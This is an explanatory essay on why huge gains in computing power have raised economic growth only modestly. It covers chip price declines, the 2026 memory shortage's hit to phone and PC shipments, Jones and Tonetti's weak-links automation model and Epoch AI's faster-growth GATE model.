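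The effect of office computers on productivity was hard to measure. Between the mid-1970s and 1986, output per production worker in the United States rose 16.9%, while output per information worker fell 6.6%. That fall doesn't necessarily mean office computers were useless. Brynjolfsson points out that if a computer system for planning deliveries lets a firm replace two truck drivers with one clerk, the firm has become more productive even though it employs more information workers.

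### Different industries buy different chips

Cheaper chips helped some industries much more than others, even before any reorganisation. Kenneth Flamm, an economist at the University of Texas, explained why at a meeting recorded in the National Academies' *Economic Growth and Semiconductor Productivity*. Each industry uses its own mix of chips, and the prices of different chips fall at very different rates. Microprocessor and DRAM prices had fallen fastest, while prices had fallen little for light-emitting diodes and for analog chips, which handle continuous signals such as sound or temperature.

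Memory chip prices fell roughly 40% a year from 1974 to 1996, and prices of logic chips, which do calculations, fell about 50% a year from 1985 to 1996, according to *U.S. Economic Growth in the Information Age* in Issues in Science and Technology. If a computer maker spent 80% of its chip budget on types that get 45% cheaper each year and the rest on types that get 5% cheaper, its chips would cost 37% less after a year. A carmaker with the opposite mix would save 13%. If chips made up 30% of the cost of a computer and 2% of the cost of a car, the computer would become about 11% cheaper to make and the car about 0.3% cheaper.

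These shares are invented, but Flamm found the same pattern in real data. Relative to their starting level, the prices carmakers paid for chips ended up much higher than the prices computer makers paid. An industry can therefore use a lot of chips and still gain little from widely reported price declines.

*Measuring Moore's Law* finds that, after their fastest declines, prices fell more slowly for memory, for custom chips from contract manufacturers, and for Intel's processors, although other economists dispute the finding for Intel. Industries that relied on those products were the most exposed to the slowdown.

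### Phones and PCs in the memory shortage of 2026

In 2026, demand from AI data centres made memory scarce and much more expensive for everyone else. Multi-year supply agreements and AI orders already take up about half of the available capacity, according to 凤凰网's *14年来首次！2027年全球手机出货量跌破10亿部* (2026), which reports the December forecast from the market research firm IDC.

Manufacturers shipped 22% fewer smartphones in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, a record fall, according to IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026). IDC expects shipments to fall 14% in 2026 and a further 12.6% in 2027, when they would drop below a billion for the first time since 2012. It expects PC shipments to fall 13.9% in 2026 and 11.2% in 2027, according to InternetUA's *Смартфони можуть стати розкішшю* (2026). PC shipments would then be 24% lower than in 2025 and,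 according to TechSpot's *PC shipments are headed for their lowest level since 2005* (2026), at their lowest in more than two decades.

| IDC's December 2026 forecast | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smartphones shipped | 1,267 million | 1,090 million | 953 million |
| Average smartphone price | $455 | $585 | $682 |
| Smartphones under $200 | 533 million | not given | 180 million |
| PCs shipped | 297 million | 256 million | 227 million |

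*Some figures for 2025 and 2026 follow from the later figures and IDC's growth rates.*

Higher memory prices affect cheap devices most because memory makes up a larger share of their cost. DRAM costs about $11 more per gigabyte than a year earlier, which adds $44 to the cost of making a $150 phone with 4 gigabytes, or 29% of its price. A $1,000 phone with 12 gigabytes costs $132 more to make, or 13% of its price, and its maker usually has a larger profit margin to absorb the increase.

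IDC now expects manufacturers to ship about 180 million phones under $200 in 2027, compared with 285 million in its previous forecast, according to GeekRadar's *IDC cuts its 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by about 105 million* (2026). Shipments of these phones were 533 million in 2025, and their expected fall is larger than the fall in all phone shipments, so the forecast implies slightly more phones above $200 in 2027 than in 2025. Some phones that used to cost less than $200 now cost more, so a buyer with only $150 to spend can't afford them.

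The loss of cheap phones also raises the average price. Suppose phones under $200 cost $150 on average in 2025, and all others cost $675. If neither price changed, the shift away from cheap phones would still raise the overall average from about $455 to $575 by 2027, which is about half the increase IDC expects. The rise in the average therefore overstates how much more a typical buyer pays for the same phone. *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that IDC expects phone makers to raise prices by 10% to 30%.

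Apple is much less exposed. IDC expects iPhone shipments to fall only 2.8% in 2027, compared with 15.8% for phones that run Google's Android, the system on most cheap models. Shipments in China are expected to fall 16.2%. *Think PC prices are bad now?* (Hunt, 2026) reports that cheap PCs are also disappearing, and IDC doesn't expect sales to recover quickly even if spending on AI slows.

These forecasts could easily be wrong by several percentage points. In August, *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* (Popal, Jeronimo and Reith, 2026) lowered IDC's December forecast for that year. Counterpoint Research expects about 81 phones to be shipped in 2027 for every 100 shipped in 2025, according to GeekRadar's *Why a 6% smartphone rebound would still leave shipments below 2025* (2026), while IDC's figures imply 75. IDC expects the memory shortage to ease in the second half of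 2028 at the earliest, and both firms expect phone shipments in 2028 to remain well below their 2025 level.

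## Why economic growth has risen far less than computing power

People have about 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s, but they are nowhere near 100 million times as productive. The economist Charles Jones uses this comparison in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) to think about how AI might affect growth. The number of transistors grew about 45% a year over 50 years, while American income per person grew about 2% a year, as it has since 1870, and so rose only 2.7-fold.

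Computers may have contributed to growth even though its rate stayed steady. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) discusses Jones's point that electricity, engines and antibiotics didn't raise the long-run growth rate either. The economy may need a supply of such inventions just to keep growing at 2%, in which case growth would have slowed without computers. This is hard to check because nobody can observe the economy without them. It also doesn't explain why such an enormous improvement in one input had such a modest effect.

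### Weak links

Jones's explanation is that production, like a chain, depends on its "weak links". The standard example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 because a rubber seal failed in cold weather. Better engines wouldn't have made up for the bad seal. Similarly, a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but somebody still has to decide which matrix to invert.

Suppose a statistician spends two hours of every ten-hour project on calculations and eight on choosing the question, checking the data and explaining the result. If a computer makes the calculations instant, each project takes eight hours and the statistician can finish 25% more projects in the same time, but a computer a million times faster still would not increase that gain.

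Economists often describe this with the following formula, where *Y* is total output, *Y*<sub>i</sub> is the amount of task *i* that gets done, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks:

*Y* = (Σ *Y*<sub>i</sub><sup>(σ−1)/σ</sup>)<sup>σ/(σ−1)</sup>

If σ is 0.5 and there are two tasks, this becomes *Y* = 1 ÷ (1/*Y*<sub>1</sub> + 1/*Y*<sub>2</sub>). With two units of each task, output is 1. With two million units of the first and still two of the second, output is just under 2. Whenever σ is below one, total output can't exceed the amount of the scarcest task.

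### Why computing's share of income can fall

Weak links also affect the share of income an economy spends on computing. When σ is below one and computers keep doing the same tasks, purchases of computing rise proportionally less than its price falls, so that share shrinks.

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) find that the share of American business income paid to information technology (IT) rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s. It has since fallen to 3.0%, even though computers are everywhere. In their view, an elasticity below one would predict this.

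The fall in the share fits their argument, but it is too small to suggest an elasticity as low as the 0.3 they use. In the formula, the share is proportional to the amount of computing per unit of output raised to the power (σ−1)/σ, where σ is the elasticity. If that amount had grown only tenfold since 2000, an elasticity of 0.3 would have reduced the share from 4.3% to about 0.02%. With the same growth, the actual fall to 3.0% implies an elasticity of about 0.86.

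One explanation, from Jones and Tonetti's model, is that firms kept giving computers new tasks, which raised computing's share of income while lower prices reduced it. That would also explain why computers' share nearly tripled between 1980 and 1999 in Jorgenson's data, even though their price was falling fast. But the same numbers could come from a low elasticity with many new tasks or a higher elasticity with few, so we can't tell from the income share alone how strong the weak links are.

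### What if computing were free?

The formula gives a limit on what cheaper computing can do for the tasks it already performs. A group of tasks with income share *s* contributes a fraction *s* of the sum in the brackets. If those tasks become free and unlimited, their part of the sum drops to zero when σ is below one, which leaves 1 − *s*. Output therefore changes by this factor:

output afterwards ÷ output before = (1 − *s*)<sup>σ/(σ−1)</sup>

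| Elasticity between tasks (σ) | Free software (2% of income) | Free IT (3%) | Free cognitive work (a third) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.01× | 1.01× | 1.2× |
| 0.5 | 1.02× | 1.03× | 1.5× |
| 0.75 | 1.06× | 1.10× | 3.4× |
| 0.9 | 1.20× | 1.32× | 38× |

At an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, unlimited free software would give the economy a one-time gain of about 2%. At 0.9, the gain would be 20%, which would add about 0.9 percentage points a year to growth if it arrived over 20 years. If cognitive work, meaning anything a person could do remotely with a computer, became unlimited and free, the gain would range from 19% to 38-fold, depending on the elasticity. At an elasticity of one, all these gains would be infinite.

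The answer therefore depends largely on the value chosen for σ. Jones and Tonetti take 0.3 from a review of studies that estimate how easily capital replaces labour. Two more recent studies found 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat all these estimates as upper bounds on σ, because a firm may move whole tasks from workers to machines when machines get cheaper, and this makes capital and labour look easier to substitute than tasks are. Their argument is sound within their model, but nobody has measured the elasticity between tasks directly, and past estimates are weak evidence of how easily firms will replace tasks that machines have never done.

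Computing has always been a small part of the economy, which would explain much of the puzzle even without a low elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity were exactly one and computing's share stayed at 3%, a 100-million-fold increase in computing power would raise output by 74%, or about 1.1% a year over 50 years.

The formula also assumes that nothing else changes, so when cognitive work becomes free, the people who used to do it produce nothing afterwards. If they all moved to the remaining human jobs, which also pay a third of national income, and were as productive there as the people already doing them, the supply of labour for those jobs would double. The gain at an elasticity of 0.3 would then rise from 19% to 48%. The original assumption is too pessimistic, but this one is too optimistic, since a laid-off accountant won't immediately be a good electrician.

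### How much past growth came from automation?

Cheaper computing can also let machines take over new tasks, and Jones and Tonetti try to measure how much this has mattered. In their model, either people or machines can do each task, and firms choose whichever is cheaper. Automation means switching a task from people to machines.

The switch itself saves almost nothing. If a worker and a machine can both do a job for $100, a firm gains nothing by changing from one to the other. But if the machine then gets 4% cheaper every year, the job costs only $44 after 20 years. The benefit comes from having moved the task to something that keeps improving. Jones and Tonetti summarise this as:

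TFP growth = baseline growth + capital's income share × (improvement of machines − improvement of people)

The baseline combines people's improvement at individual tasks with all other sources of total factor productivity (TFP) growth. Jones and Tonetti can't observe how fast people improve at each task, so they infer it from the growth in labour's productivity. Some of that growth occurs because machines take over some tasks and workers concentrate on the rest, which raises output per worker even if nobody gets better at anything. Jones and Tonetti estimate this effect and subtract it.

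The explanation depends on the key assumption that the tasks firms automate next use, on average, at least as much labour as the other tasks people still do. The justification is Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines tend to be good at things people find hard, such as complicated arithmetic, and bad at things people find easy, such as walking. Firms would then automate the tasks at which people are least productive, and those use a lot of labour.

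Jones and Tonetti also need to know which tasks machines took over, and when. Nobody had collected such data, so they used Deep Research, an AI research tool in ChatGPT, to list at least 100 essential tasks for each industry and estimate how far firms had automated each one by various dates. By its estimates, machines did 33% of tasks in American business in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. On average, machines took over about 1.7% of the tasks people still did each year.

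Combining these estimates, Jones and Tonetti find that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. The baseline was about −0.1%, so nearly all TFP growth came from better machines doing a growing share of the work. In the computer industry, machines improved at least 9.5 points a year faster than people.

Jones and Tonetti then ask what would have happened if machines had improved just as fast but firms had automated no tasks beyond those already automated in 1950. At least 87% of TFP growth between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened. Machines would have become extremely good at a fixed set of tasks, and the remaining tasks would have limited growth. This suggests that cheaper chips raised growth mainly because firms found new uses for them, and much less because old uses became cheaper.

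The 87% estimate is sensitive to the assumed elasticity. It falls to 57% with an elasticity of 0.1 and rises to 134% with an elasticity of 0.5, which would mean that productivity would have fallen without new automation. The result depends even more on the AI tool's estimates. If the true rate of automation was half what the tool estimated, the minimum gap between machines and people shrinks from 3.6 points to 0.1, and the method shows only that at least a few percent of TFP growth would have disappeared. A language model's estimates of how factories worked in 1957 are a weak basis for such a sensitive calculation. Jones and Tonetti call the measurement "heroic" and plan to repeat it many times to see how much the answers vary, but repetition won't reveal an error that the tool makes every time.

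The estimates have also changed between drafts. *Past Automation and Future AI*, Balsinde's (2026) summary of a talk Jones and Tonetti gave in February, reports that automation explained around half of past growth. The 87% comes from the March 2026 draft, which still includes a warning that its numbers may change.

### Two simulated futures

To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop in which output funds research, research produces ideas, and ideas improve machines. The improved machines then take over more tasks, including research tasks. They simulate this loop at two speeds.

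In the first simulation, machines keep improving at the rate they did in American business as a whole. Growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and income in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be if growth stayed at 2%. In the second, machines everywhere improve as fast as they did in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. At that point the model no longer describes a possible economy, since land and energy would run short long before.

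In the results Jones showed in May 2026, the gain by 2060 in the slow simulation was 15%, down from 19% in Jones's February slides. The fast simulation had become considerably faster, with growth of 13% by 2040.

In the long run, the slow simulation is also less tame than it looks. Growth explodes if the feedback loop is strong enough, and Jones and Tonetti give a rough formula for its strength:

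strength of feedback ≈ (improvement of people + rate of automation ÷ (1 − σ)) ÷ growth in output

If the result is above one, growth speeds up without limit. In the slow simulation, people improve 0.5% a year, the automation rate is 1.7%, output growth is 3% (including population growth) and the elasticity is 0.3, which gives a result of 0.98. The fast simulation has an automation rate of about 4%, which gives 2.1. If the elasticity were 0.5 and nothing else changed, the slow simulation's result would be 1.3, so its growth would also eventually speed up without limit.

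Whether all tasks are eventually automated matters less over the next few decades. Jones and Tonetti ran the slow simulation with all tasks eventually automated, with 3% of tasks always left to people, and with a share left to people that shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. The three paths look the same for about 75 years.

Jones warns that AI's harms may arrive sooner than its benefits. Large economic gains require automating nearly all the weak links, but a criminal who uses AI to break just one, for example by hacking the financial system, can do a lot of damage. Jones therefore asks whether governments should tax GPUs and spend the money on safety, which would make AI hardware more expensive.

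### Models that predict much faster growth

Epoch AI's *GATE* also treats tasks as complements, yet it predicts far faster growth. Its default settings gave world growth of 23% in 2027, according to *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, an Empiricrafting podcast episode by two sceptical economists. World output normally grows about 3% a year.

The main difference is that in *GATE*, the share of today's human tasks that AI can do depends on effective compute. Once automation begins, each tenfold increase in the effective compute used for training adds the same share of tasks. Suppose full automation requires a millionfold increase. That would take six years if effective compute grew tenfold a year, but 44 years if it grew only because hardware price-performance improved 37% a year.

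Compute also determines how much work AI does on each task. *GATE* divides the compute available for running models by the amount a task requires to get the number of "digital workers". Copying a digital worker takes only more compute, so the labour supply can grow as quickly as society adds chips and improves software. By default, *GATE* assumes that people whose tasks AI takes over move to the remaining tasks.

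A simplified version shows how such a model can produce fast growth even when weak links strongly constrain output. The table shows how much the economy's combined labour increases if the elasticity is 0.3, all tasks are equally important and every automated task has unlimited digital workers.

| Share of today's human tasks automated | Displaced workers stop working | Displaced workers move to other tasks |
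|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.2× | 2.1× |
| 90% | 2.7× | 27× |
| 99% | 7.2× | 720× |

Output would rise less than this, because capital and land also matter. The table shows that growth depends heavily on how fast tasks are automated. At Jones and Tonetti's historical rate of 1.7% a year, automating 40% of the tasks people now do would take 30 years. If displaced workers move to other tasks, the doubling of labour would amount to growth of about 2.5% a year. If the same change took five years, labour would grow almost 16% a year. Economists who agree about weak links could therefore still differ about growth by a factor of six if they expect automation to proceed at different speeds.

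Cheaper hardware can therefore make growth accelerate in a model with weak links, provided that it keeps opening up new tasks. *Catchup growth technical note* (Latham-Proença, 2026) derives a rising growth rate from a continuing fall in the quality-adjusted cost of automation alone. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews earlier models in which AI does more of the work in production, and finds that growth typically speeds up while labour's share of income falls.

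*GATE*'s headline numbers are hard to take seriously as forecasts. In the model, an imaginary planner makes all the investment decisions to maximise people's lifetime consumption. Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* concedes that some predictions are unrealistic, including that the planner immediately puts 20% of world output into AI. It also says that AI would need robots and other equipment to do physical work, whereas *GATE* lets software replace people in every task. *On Not Feeling the AGI*, a commentary on *GATE*, adds that the model leaves out regulatory, legal and social obstacles, which matter most if AI progress is gradual.

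Other omissions make *GATE* too cautious. It holds all technology outside AI constant, so its AI systems never invent a better battery or drug.

Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* describes a less aggressive version of the model, with added uncertainty among investors, more difficulty for workers changing tasks, and a planner that can ignore some of the benefits of research. In this version, world growth still reached 12% by the time AI had automated 40% of tasks, about as fast as East Asian economies grew in their best years. Epoch AI accepts that no single model can include every bottleneck, but is wary of adding more just to make the results less extreme.

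### Where the two sides disagree

The main assumptions of the two models compare as follows.

| Question | Jones and Tonetti | *GATE* |
|---|---|---|
| Are tasks complements? | Yes | Yes |
| What drives automation? | A general stock of ideas | Effective compute |
| How fast does it go? | In line with past automation, in one of two versions | As fast as compute allows |
| Can machines do physical work? | Slowly, task by task | As easily as cognitive work |
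| Does other technology improve? | Yes | No |
| Who decides on investment? | A fixed 20% of output | A planner looking far ahead |

Coey (2026) argues in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that Jones and Tonetti's model contains nothing specific to AI. In the model, a new idea improves machines by the same percentage at every task, but real companies would direct their research at the bottlenecks because fixing those is most profitable. The model also has no digital workers and no separate loop in which AI improves AI. Its data mostly come from before the recent advances in AI, and those advances may have changed the relationships that Jones and Tonetti take as fixed.

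These are good objections to the slow simulation but weaker ones to the fast simulation, which already assumes that all machines will improve as quickly as the computer industry's did. Coey acknowledges that suggesting improvements to a model is far easier than building a better one.

The blog Bayesian Investor predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040. It disagrees with Jones and Tonetti less about the elasticity between human and machine tasks than about how long people will remain the weak links. Earlier machines each did one job, but general-purpose AI can transfer what it learns between jobs, so the blog predicts that robots will match typical human workers by around the end of the 2020s. After that, the weak links would be things like energy, and the elasticity would stop mattering. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep some jobs, such as rewiring an old building or calming a confused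 patient with dementia, for at least several decades.

Jones replies mostly with historical examples. Self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after DARPA, the American military's research agency, began running races for them. In 2016, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton recommended that hospitals stop training radiologists, yet there are now more radiologists and they earn more, because reading scans is only part of the job. Both examples show how long the last few tasks can take to automate. But they involve systems built for a single purpose, and the optimists argue that newer AI isn't limited in that way.

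*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) finds that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, rather than how soon it will arrive. Economists' forecasts therefore suggest that faster AI progress alone wouldn't settle this disagreement.

### Data that could settle it

The simplest test is economic growth, which can quickly rule out the most extreme paths. In Jones and Tonetti's fast simulation, growth is already above 4% at the start, about twice the normal American rate. *GATE*'s default path would be obvious within a year. But its absence might only mean that nobody invested 20% of world output in AI, so it would be little evidence about weak links. Growth also can't distinguish the three versions of Jones and Tonetti's slow simulation for most of this century.

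The rate of automation would be more informative. If machines took over only 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year from 2023 to 2030, the optimists would be wrong about speed. A rate of 4% or more across the economy would be close to the fast simulation. Measuring the rate properly would require repeated surveys of what workers do, with physical tasks counted separately because the two sides disagree most about robots.

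Economists could estimate the elasticity of substitution between tasks by studying firms in which AI makes one task almost free. Suppose programming accounts for 30% of a software company's costs and becomes free, while the company keeps the same staff and equipment for everything else. Its output should rise about 17% if the elasticity is 0.3, and nearly triple if it is 0.75. Comparing companies that got the same AI tools at different times would help separate this effect from changes in demand.

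The income share of computing will be hard to interpret after 2025. When tasks are complements, a higher price raises the share, so the memory and chip shortages of 2026 could increase it without any new automation. Economists could avoid this problem by examining tasks that computers already did in 2000, such as payroll. If spending on computing for those tasks has almost vanished and new uses make up the total, the elasticity of substitution between tasks is low, and Jones and Tonetti are right about why the overall share held up. If firms still spend a similar share of their income on computing for those tasks, the elasticity is closer to one, and cheaper computing could raise growth more than their simulations allow.
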